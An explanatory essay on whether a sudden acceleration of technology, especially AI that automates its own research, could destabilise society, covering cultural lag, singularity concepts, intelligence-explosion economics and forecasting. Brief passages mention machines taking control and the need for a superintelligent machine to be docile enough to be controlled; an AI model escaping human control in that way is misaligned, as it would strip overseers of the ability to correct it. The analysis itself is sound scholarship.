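# Could a Sudden Acceleration of Technology Destabilise Society?

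## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

The worry is that progress in hardware and software could speed up so sharply that people, firms and governments would have no time to adjust, and that a society could break down under changes it would have absorbed if they had come more slowly. Most other worries about a new technology concern what it can do, for example that a weapon can kill, a machine can take over someone's work, or a network of cameras can help a ruler find his opponents. The worry over pace is about a century old, and its early versions did not involve thinking machines, but advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have revived it.

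The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in hardware and software can suddenly speed up.
2. Fast progress brings shocks that nobody foresaw.
3. Societies adapt at a limited rate.
4. People, institutions or states that fall behind lose resources or power.

Therefore a sudden acceleration of technology could destabilise society.

The argument depends most on the premise about adaptation. If a society could change its habits and rules as fast as its technology changed, nobody would fall behind, however sharp the acceleration. Surprise makes things worse because people don't prepare for a change they don't expect, but even an expected change can do harm. A town may know the exact date on which its only factory will close and still fail to find its workers other jobs by then. The weakest step in the argument is from the premise about losses to the conclusion. Groups often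 lose money and influence in countries that remain orderly. For society as a whole to suffer, the losses have to reach the institutions that maintain order and supplies, or leave the losers both desperate and strong enough to fight.

### Speed, level and the other terms

Acceleration means a rise in the rate of technological progress. Progress can be fast without accelerating, and exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, is easily confused with acceleration. CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially but the owner never suddenly becomes rich. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for several decades, doubling roughly every eighteen months and increasing about a hundredfold in ten years. That growth was very fast but steady. Acceleration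 in the strict sense would mean that the doubling time itself shrank. If it fell to nine months, computing power would increase roughly 10,000-fold in ten years. The distinction is not absolute, because under steady exponential growth each year's addition is still larger than the last, and people who have to cope with amounts rather than percentages may find even a steady trend too much. Still, a steady trend gives people warning that they would not get from a sudden break in it.

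A shock is a change so large and quick that people and institutions must respond before they have prepared. The same event can be a shock in one country and a nuisance in another that had prepared for it. Capacity to adapt is how fast a society can change its skills, rules, defences and institutions to suit new conditions. It varies within a society. A firm can switch software in weeks, while a parliament may need years to pass a law and a student needs years to become a nurse. Destabilisation is a lasting loss of a society's ability to keep order, meet needs or settle conflicts. A recession that puts millions out of work but ends three years later is disruption rather than destabilisation, because the society recovers.

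The speed of a change can cause harm even when the level it reaches would not. Suppose a village school gains 200 pupils over ten years. The head hires teachers gradually, and the council adds a classroom. If the same 200 children arrive on one Monday in September, lessons take place in the corridor and some children have no teacher. The school ends up with the same number of pupils either way, so the trouble comes from the speed. One test for a danger of speed is whether the harm would disappear if the same change took fifty years. A nuclear bomb would kill as many people if physicists had needed another century to build it, so its destructive power is a danger of level. If a rival suddenly gets the bomb before anyone has worked out a defence or a treaty, the danger is partly one of speed.

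### Lag, crisis and future shock

The best-known name for slow adaptation is "cultural lag", which the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced in 1922 in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*. He divided culture into a material part, such as tools and buildings, and a non-material part, such as laws, beliefs and customs. He argued that the material part changes faster because inventions accumulate exponentially, while people are reluctant to give up their ideals and rules. Cultural lag is the interval before the rules catch up. In his classic example, cars became faster and more efficient before towns had built suitable roads or settled on traffic rules, which put drivers and pedestrians in danger.

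Later sociologists criticised Ogburn's theory on several grounds. John Mueller objected in 1938 that Ogburn compared things with no common scale, so nobody could measure the gap between them. C. Wright Mills argued in 1959 that the theory presents a judgement about which changes ought to have happened as a statement about their timing. Other critics added that society also shapes technology, since organised interests often decide which technologies appear. These objections weaken Ogburn's general theory more than they weaken the narrower premise that societies adapt at a limited rate. Researchers can date the first sale of a product and the first law that regulates it, and count the injuries in between, without any theory of culture as a whole. Mills's objection still applies, however, because somebody has to decide what counts as having adapted.

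Ogburn's lag eventually closes, but the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) explained in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune*, why it might stop doing so. He argued that since the industrial revolution began, faster machines and communications had done little to shorten operations, because human reaction times and habits set how long they took. Instead, companies, armies and states did larger things in the same time over a larger area. This expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created, through new territory and broader political unions. By the middle of the twentieth century, operations had grown to about the size of the Earth, so expansion could no longer absorb the tensions from further acceleration.

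Von Neumann's clearest example was war. Even in the First World War, observers remarked that a British admiral could lose the empire in an afternoon, but navies of that period were fairly safe against technical surprise. With nuclear weapons, he feared, a minor invention could settle a conflict before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. In a separate article on atomic defence, he added that even if a defender knew all fifty of an enemy's possible tricks and had an answer to each, the answer would have to come almost the instant the trick appeared. Since the danger remains in this case even when the defender has foreseen every trick, the argument can hold even if its premise about surprise is weak.

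The essay also contains that premise. Von Neumann wrote that experience shows nobody can work out in advance how a new technology will transform politics and social relations, and that most first guesses are wrong. His own guesses support this. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that large-scale control of the climate would probably come in a similar time, but neither happened. He also expected the crisis to outgrow all earlier patterns by 1980. There had been no nuclear war by then, although he had refused to predict one. This record is consistent with his remark that the human species seems able to come through such tests "after varying amounts of trouble", but it is equally consistent with good luck, and surviving one period of danger is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

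Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) placed the limit on adaptation in individuals rather than institutions. Toffler, an American writer, used the phrase for the stress and disorientation of people who undergo too much change in too short a time. He thought societies moving from an industrial to a "super-industrial" age were in this condition. He also thought people could slow or steer the change, and he called for new personal and social regulators to keep it at a pace people could respond to. This gives the premise about adaptation a psychological basis, but individual distress does not necessarily destabilise a society, since many people can feel overwhelmed in a country whose courts, shops and power stations all work.

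### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers on the speed-up itself often use the word "singularity", but they mean different things by it. The word goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Ulam's account, in which ever faster progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. At some singularities the function goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity it approaches no limit, not even infinity, and takes almost every possible value. Read strictly, the phrase suggests a loss of predictability more than a very steep curve, but Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation, so the exact wording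 should not be given much weight.

A decade after von Neumann's essay, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a mechanism that could produce a sudden speed-up. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not present it chiefly as a threat. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, traces Good's idea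 of an intelligence explosion to 1959 and notes that in 1951 Alan Turing already expected machines to take control at some stage.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's word "singularity". He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge argued that people outpace natural selection because they can test possibilities in their heads instead of waiting for generations to live or die, and that a mind that could run such tests much faster would outpace people in the same way. He thought existing models of the world would be useless after that point.

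Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later sorted these ideas into three schools in a post on the institute's blog (MIRI, 2007). The schools rely on different premises of the argument about society, and an author who shifts from one school to another can seem to have proved more than he has.

Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. It depends only on the premise about speed. In the strong form that MIRI describes, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which people can extend into the future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. The strong form is hard to reconcile with the premise that nobody sees the shocks coming, although people may be able to forecast the power of computers without being able to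 forecast how they will use them. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the world was in the singularity, he also described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, which places him nearer to this school than to the others.

Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction, often called an "event horizon". This sense needs an extreme form of the premise about surprise. Strictly, it needs no premise about speed, because a mind far beyond the human would be hard to predict even if it took a century to arrive. It also supports pessimism less than it appears to, because if nobody can say anything about the world beyond the horizon, that includes whether it will be unstable. The only conclusion is that preparation would be guesswork.

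The idea of an intelligence explosion is a narrower thesis about machines. The philosopher David Thorstad describes a sequence in which artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, the improvement accelerates, and the agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers. The thesis requires the strongest form of the premise about speed, and whether it holds depends on how strong the feedback in AI research is. If it does hold, the premise about limited adaptation needs little further argument, because no school or parliament could keep up. Whether people would then lose power depends on how the machines and their owners behave, which was the point of Good's remark about docility.

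### Why superintelligence is optional

None of the four premises mentions a machine cleverer than a human. Von Neumann's computers contained up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and did accounts and engineering sums, and he attributed the crisis of his time to nuclear energy, automation, better communications and the prospect of climate control. Vinge observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and thought that without superhuman minds the result would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge considered this the lesser outcome, but it is the central case for the argument about destabilisation, because Ogburn described a society that cannot absorb what it has invented.

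The worry also does not require hostile machines. Suppose a program finds flaws in other software and does exactly what its user asks. If criminals get it a month before hospitals and banks can repair their systems, the harm comes from the criminals' head start. Research on making AI systems follow human intentions would not remove that head start.

AI does change the limit on speed in von Neumann's account. He relied on human reaction times to explain why faster technology had spread operations over a larger area instead of shortening them. Once software carries out an entire operation, human reaction times no longer determine how long it takes, while elections, trials and apprenticeships still run at a human pace. The newer fear is of running out of time, rather than running out of room as in von Neumann's 1955 *Fortune* article. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper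 from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The paper's list of resulting challenges includes new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rule with the help of AI, both of which people could bring about with entirely obedient machines. Governments would face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, in less time than many of them now take to plan and build a railway.

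## Could progress in hardware and software suddenly speed up?

Computing power grew at a steady rate for decades, so anyone who expects a sudden acceleration has to explain what would cause it. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. In an overhang, hardware accumulates until a missing piece of software puts it all to use at once. In a feedback loop, AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems, which then do the research faster. As of 2026, there is more evidence for the feedback loop, but an overhang could make the loop start more abruptly.

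### Overhangs

Several well-known AI researchers had argued that computers would cheaply match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, that software for human-level AI would follow within another two, and that it would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg examined this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). The doubtful step is from hardware to software, because having a fast enough computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their conference talk, Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. If so, ten thousand researchers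 would probably not achieve more in a year than a thousand would in ten.

In that case, the later the missing insight comes, the more sudden its effects will be. If the software is ready early, the first human-level AI will need about the most powerful computer its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the software comes late, hardware will have kept improving. Suppose the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every eighteen months, and the software arrives fifteen years after that budget could first have run it. That computing power will have doubled ten times, so money that would once have paid for one copy will pay for about a thousand. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), pointed out that there might also be enough hardware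 to run such a program much faster than human speed.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would be fairly gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a breakthrough that is both late and gradual. A late breakthrough would be harder for society to adapt to. Few people would have prepared for it after decades of disappointing results, and Sandberg doubted that anyone would maintain extensive precautions against something that seemed unlikely.

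The AI industry of 2026 does not look much like the late case, because its companies are not leaving chips idle while they wait for an insight. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the leading companies are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But a different kind of overhang is possible, because a company with enough chips can run an enormous number of copies of a model once it has trained it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that its computers can produce in a day by the 500,000 or so that models used, in one set of research tests, to do what might take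 a person a working day. The estimate applies only once a model can do expert research at about today's running costs, and OpenAI would have to divert the chips from paying customers.

This stock of computing power would produce a sudden jump only if one missing skill were holding everything else back. If abilities improve gradually, companies use up the stock gradually too. So far the change has been rapid but piecemeal. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts it above 90% by November. People still set the higher-level direction of research. If judgement about what to try turns out to be the last missing skill, and a single new model supplies it, something close to Shulman and Sandberg's late case could still happen.

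### Why software loops run faster than hardware loops

Good's intelligence explosion is a feedback loop, but many ordinary technologies have them too. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, but people have remained essential to the work. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research could differ because AI systems would take over a growing share of it, so each software advance would speed up more of the process that produces the next one.

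A software loop can be very short. An engineer who finds a more efficient way to run a model can install it on existing chips almost immediately, and the same chips can then run more AI researchers. Better chips have to be made in factories and installed in data centres that take years to build. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, estimates that a loop takes decades if it involves replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, months if it involves a better method for a model's main training run, and seconds if it only changes the supporting software through which a model works. The very short loops probably run out of improvements soon, because they leave the model itself unchanged. A speed-up that takes only a year or two would have to come mainly from software, though hardware improvements could reinforce it later.

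### When does progress accelerate?

Economists often describe the loop with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technological progress in general:

Ȧ = L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, Ȧ is how fast it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

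With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. In units where L equals A, the equation becomes

Ȧ = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportional improvement per unit of time:

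Ȧ/A = A^(λ−β)

Researchers call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software gets better, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls and progress fades. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

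If λ = 1 and r = 1.5, then β = 2/3, and each doubling takes about 0.79 (2^(−1/3)) times as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two lower values of r. In every row, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months.

| r | β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
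| 1.5 | 2/3 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |

With r at 1.5, progress becomes ten times as fast after about ten doublings, which takes a little over four years. If the pattern never ended, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. No physical process can do that, so the equation can describe only part of an acceleration. With r at 0.5, replacing people with a much larger AI workforce would still give research a large initial boost, but it would wear off. Full automation of research is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate.

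### How strong is the loop?

Chan and colleagues took their values of r from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on progress in three subfields of AI research and on the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. On these figures, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress.

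The average values give an r of about 1.4, slightly lower than in the worked example, but each doubling shortens the next by more. This is because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio, which determines whether progress accelerates at all.

The estimates are shaky. For two of the three subfields, the range with a 90% chance of containing the true value extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other, so the data do not rule out that progress would fade. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6, when one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. One possible reason is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues warn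 that this would make r look too high. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.4, the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17, so the odd value affects confidence in r more than it affects the timing.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. Most estimates of r leave out improvements that companies make to an AI system after its main training run. The model also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one.

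Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied the loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human staff or computing power. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort (algorithms are more efficient if they need less computing power to train an equally capable model);
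- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The return to research corresponds to r, except that Cunningham and colleagues count both chips and people as research effort. They set the return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, so one extra point requires about 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, it also requires about 15% more research effort. If each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, that increase is enough to produce the next point,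 and progress sustains itself.

Nobody has measured the gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold, which would require a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' figure very likely too high, so 9% is probably too high as well. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would put the gain at no more than about 4% a point.

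The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency for the largest models that range from about 2.5 times to 10 times a year. If the true figure were ten while research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The threshold would be higher if total research inputs were more than tripling each year and algorithms were not improving any faster, because the return would then be lower. This is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The central values suggest that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they don't establish this firmly. The gain from the last few points could also be larger than the average over all 16, and Cunningham and colleagues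 think the gain per point is probably rising.

The two papers reach compatible conclusions because they describe different stages. Chan and colleagues mainly consider what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, when better software would directly add researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model to the present, when people and chips still limit how much a better AI system can speed up progress. Both groups agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but Chan and colleagues put more weight on how quickly newer systems may be approaching it, because they want governments to prepare before an acceleration begins. Cunningham and colleagues focus more on measurement, and list figures that AI companies could publish to settle the question.

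Researchers disagree more about r, the return to research. In the simple model, full automation would leave progress at a constant exponential rate if r is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, but would make progress accelerate if r is between 1.2 and 1.9. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress, but the speed-up lasts only while companies keep adding people and chips.

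### What could hold the loop back?

Because of diminishing returns, agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have all needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. The estimates of r already allow for this, and central values above 1 suggest that a growing AI workforce could overcome it. But economists have tested these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, and the equations may not hold if the research workforce grows a hundredfold in a short time. Some improvements also have little room to continue. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. At some level of software quality r must drop below 1, and researchers don't know how much progress is possible before then.

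Computing power may be a tighter limit, because AI researchers need it for their experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, more efficient software would not remove the limit by itself. A given experiment would need less computing power, but the largest training runs would become more powerful, and experiments would have to keep up.

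The main reply is that experiments may not have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some of the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and better research methods might extend this. But the evidence is mixed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains a model with a lot of computing power, but relatively small gains when it uses little. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might therefore overlook the next invention of this kind, or find it and be unable to use it. A lack of hardware would then hold back software, the reverse of an overhang. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

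A shortage of data could also slow progress. According to one projection, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI companies have found a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change a program, run it and see whether it works better. In biology, though, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

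The acceleration could be real but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes much better at making algorithms more efficient without becoming much better at most economically valuable work. Ord similarly suggests that even with unlimited computing power, a system of the current type might do poorly on tasks where nobody has a clear way to score its answers. A narrow acceleration could spread to other work if the AI discovered, for example, a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

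Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed, research becomes at most ten times as fast. If AI then takes over half of what remains, the limit rises to twenty times. The last few steps of automation therefore matter much more than the early ones. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for a person to respond. They expect competition to push companies to give AI the remaining human tasks too, including reviewing AI's work.

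Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) modelled both software and hardware research and found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. This result shows only what is mathematically possible, and researchers still lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much they will slow everything else down. If automation stalls, progress may speed up only temporarily. Suppose the cost of training a model has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part to nothing, training costs half as much as before and then stops getting cheaper.

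Training runs take time even when people do none of the work. They can currently last three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Companies would therefore have to get several doublings out of one training run, or improve their models without starting a new run. They can already make some improvements by training an existing model further, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far these methods can go.

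In Jones's equation, improvements compound continuously, but Ord points out that in a real loop they compound only when a new version starts work. Ord calls the length of each loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year, so AI capability can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain from each generation. A mathematical singularity would require the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

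His result does not rule out an enormous speed-up. If each loop took three months and added the square of the current level, a level of 1 would grow to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. Ord finds a milder course plausible. AI would shorten the generation time until it reached a minimum, while progress moved from an exponential rate set by human researchers to a much faster one set by machines. Progress would later level off as the technology approached its limits. The move to the faster rate would be the dangerous period for people who have to adapt.

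### How fast is AI improving?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Pistillo and colleagues give a doubling time of roughly four months for AI capabilities. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can measure. By mid-2028 it would be six weeks of full-time work if it doubled every seven months, about ten months if it doubled every four, and about four years if it doubled every three. Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations point to AI research projects that take months being automated by then.

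Progress looks less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where it sped up once, in 2024, and has since been fast but steady. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

Whether a curve bends upwards also depends on how researchers measure intelligence. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Time horizons have a further problem, because a system that became perfectly reliable at one kind of task would have an infinite horizon even if it lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. A steepening line on either measure is therefore weak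 evidence of an intelligence explosion unless other evidence shows that AI is speeding up research.

Some evidence of that kind has appeared inside the companies. Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that AI "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to a METR report cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably with help from its own AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues also report that Anthropic expects it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The doubled rate of improvement is an acceleration in the strict sense, and the most direct sign of one so far. But it concerns one company and the kind of task on which a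 narrow acceleration would show up first, and it does not separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff.

Forecasters have responded to such evidence by moving their predicted dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date, by which he thinks this is as likely as not to have happened, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group said that its timelines had become slightly shorter again, and on 10 November 2026 it published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These are the judgements of a small group, and a shift of more than a year within a few months shows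 how sensitive they are to new evidence and changes in the group's model.

Automated coding also falls far short of an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast does not cover how much faster progress would then become. In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the rate of growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. They answered before most of the automation of 2026, so their estimates might well be higher now. Clark could still be right about automation even if the rate of growth does not triple. If r is close to 1, a company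 could hand all its research to AI and progress could then continue at a constant rate.

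## Why might fast progress bring shocks that nobody foresaw?

Forecasters can use trend curves to debate how soon AI research will speed up, but they have no such curves for what happens after a new ability reaches banks, hospitals and armies. People can fail to foresee a shock at that stage in three ways.

A shock can surprise people because they never imagined that kind of event. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because the gases didn't burn or poison anyone, and chemists realised only in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. In other cases people expect the event but don't know when it will happen. Alan Greenspan, then head of the American central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in the stock market in 1996, and the crash still surprised investors when it came about three years later. People may also understand every part of a system but not foresee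 how the parts will affect each other. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg gives this example in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* to show how trading programs can misread the news, because a program that stops to check a report will act too late.

People can be surprised even by events they were warned about. *An urgent call to get better prepared for unexpected events* (Spaanderman, 2018), a study for the Dutch central bank, discusses risks that officials have calculated and accepted. A flood that engineers expect once in 10,000 years could still come tomorrow, but people tend to remember only that the risk was small. When the flood comes, they react as if nobody had ever mentioned it.

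### How speed adds to surprise

Gradual progress can suddenly change what people are able to do. Sandberg gives the example of driving. A navigation computer has minutes to plan a route, and computers of the 1990s were fast enough for that. Steering a car requires decisions within seconds. Computers were too slow for this until about 2006, when cars became able to drive themselves across natural terrain. Faster computers have since made them drive better. The social effects came later, since driverless taxis took more than another decade to reach paying passengers.

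People who follow only the speed of computers can miss such a threshold, because they rarely know how much speed a task needs. Suppose engineers believe that a task needs computers 100 times as fast as today's. They will expect it in about ten years if speed doubles every eighteen months, and in about five if it doubles every nine. If a tenfold gain is actually enough, the change arrives after about five years in the slower case and two and a half in the faster one. Acceleration halves the error in the forecast, but it also halves the time to prepare, so a country that needs four years would be ready only in the slower case.

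It is harder to predict when new ideas will arrive than when chips will get faster. Sandberg points out that predicting a theoretical insight is often as hard as having it. Better algorithms have often contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, so even a perfect forecast of computing power would miss much of it. A software-driven speed-up like the one Chan and colleagues describe would depend heavily on these hard-to-predict improvements in algorithms.

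People also learn about a technology by watching it fail, which takes time. The testing needed to find a software fault is roughly proportional to the average time between failures. A fault that causes trouble at random about once a year has a 63% chance of appearing in a product that stays in use for a year. If a new version replaces the product after three months, the chance falls to 22%, and the fault may pass unnoticed into the next version. Wider use helps, because ten times as many users will usually meet the fault ten times as soon. But wider use helps less with harms that develop slowly in the outside world, such as a teaching program that leaves children unable to write without it.

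There is even less time to learn when automated systems react to one another. Engineers call systems tightly coupled if a disturbance in one passes to the next with almost no delay, and Spaanderman sees payment services moving in this direction. Each part may then work as designed while the whole system fails. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a company that doubles its number of programs needs about four times as much testing just to check every pair. Sandberg also cites research suggesting that financial markets behave differently when trading programs outnumber the available strategies. Some programs must then share a strategy, and those programs may all sell at once.

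For governments, the delay in learning creates the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody knows its effects well enough to regulate it. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Sandberg regards this as partly a problem of speed, because nobody can make a rational decision before the necessary information arrives. Suppose a technology takes twelve years to become hard to remove and its harm takes five years to appear. The government then has seven years to act on what it knows. If the next technology becomes hard to remove within four years and its harm still takes five to appear, the government learns of the harm only after the technology has become hard to remove.

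Fast progress can also ease the dilemma, because a company may replace a program much sooner than it would have replaced a railway. But users can still depend on a technology after a particular version is replaced. A hospital that no longer employs typists can switch to different dictation software but can't easily do without any. Collingridge advised keeping technologies flexible and introducing them in steps small enough to learn from, which a sudden acceleration would make difficult.

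### Jumps and missed forecasts

The research group AI Impacts tried to find out how often progress departs from its trend in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

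AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large jump in 15 of them. In 12 of those, a large jump was also robust, and only ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain them. Even in these trends, large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of progress on average.

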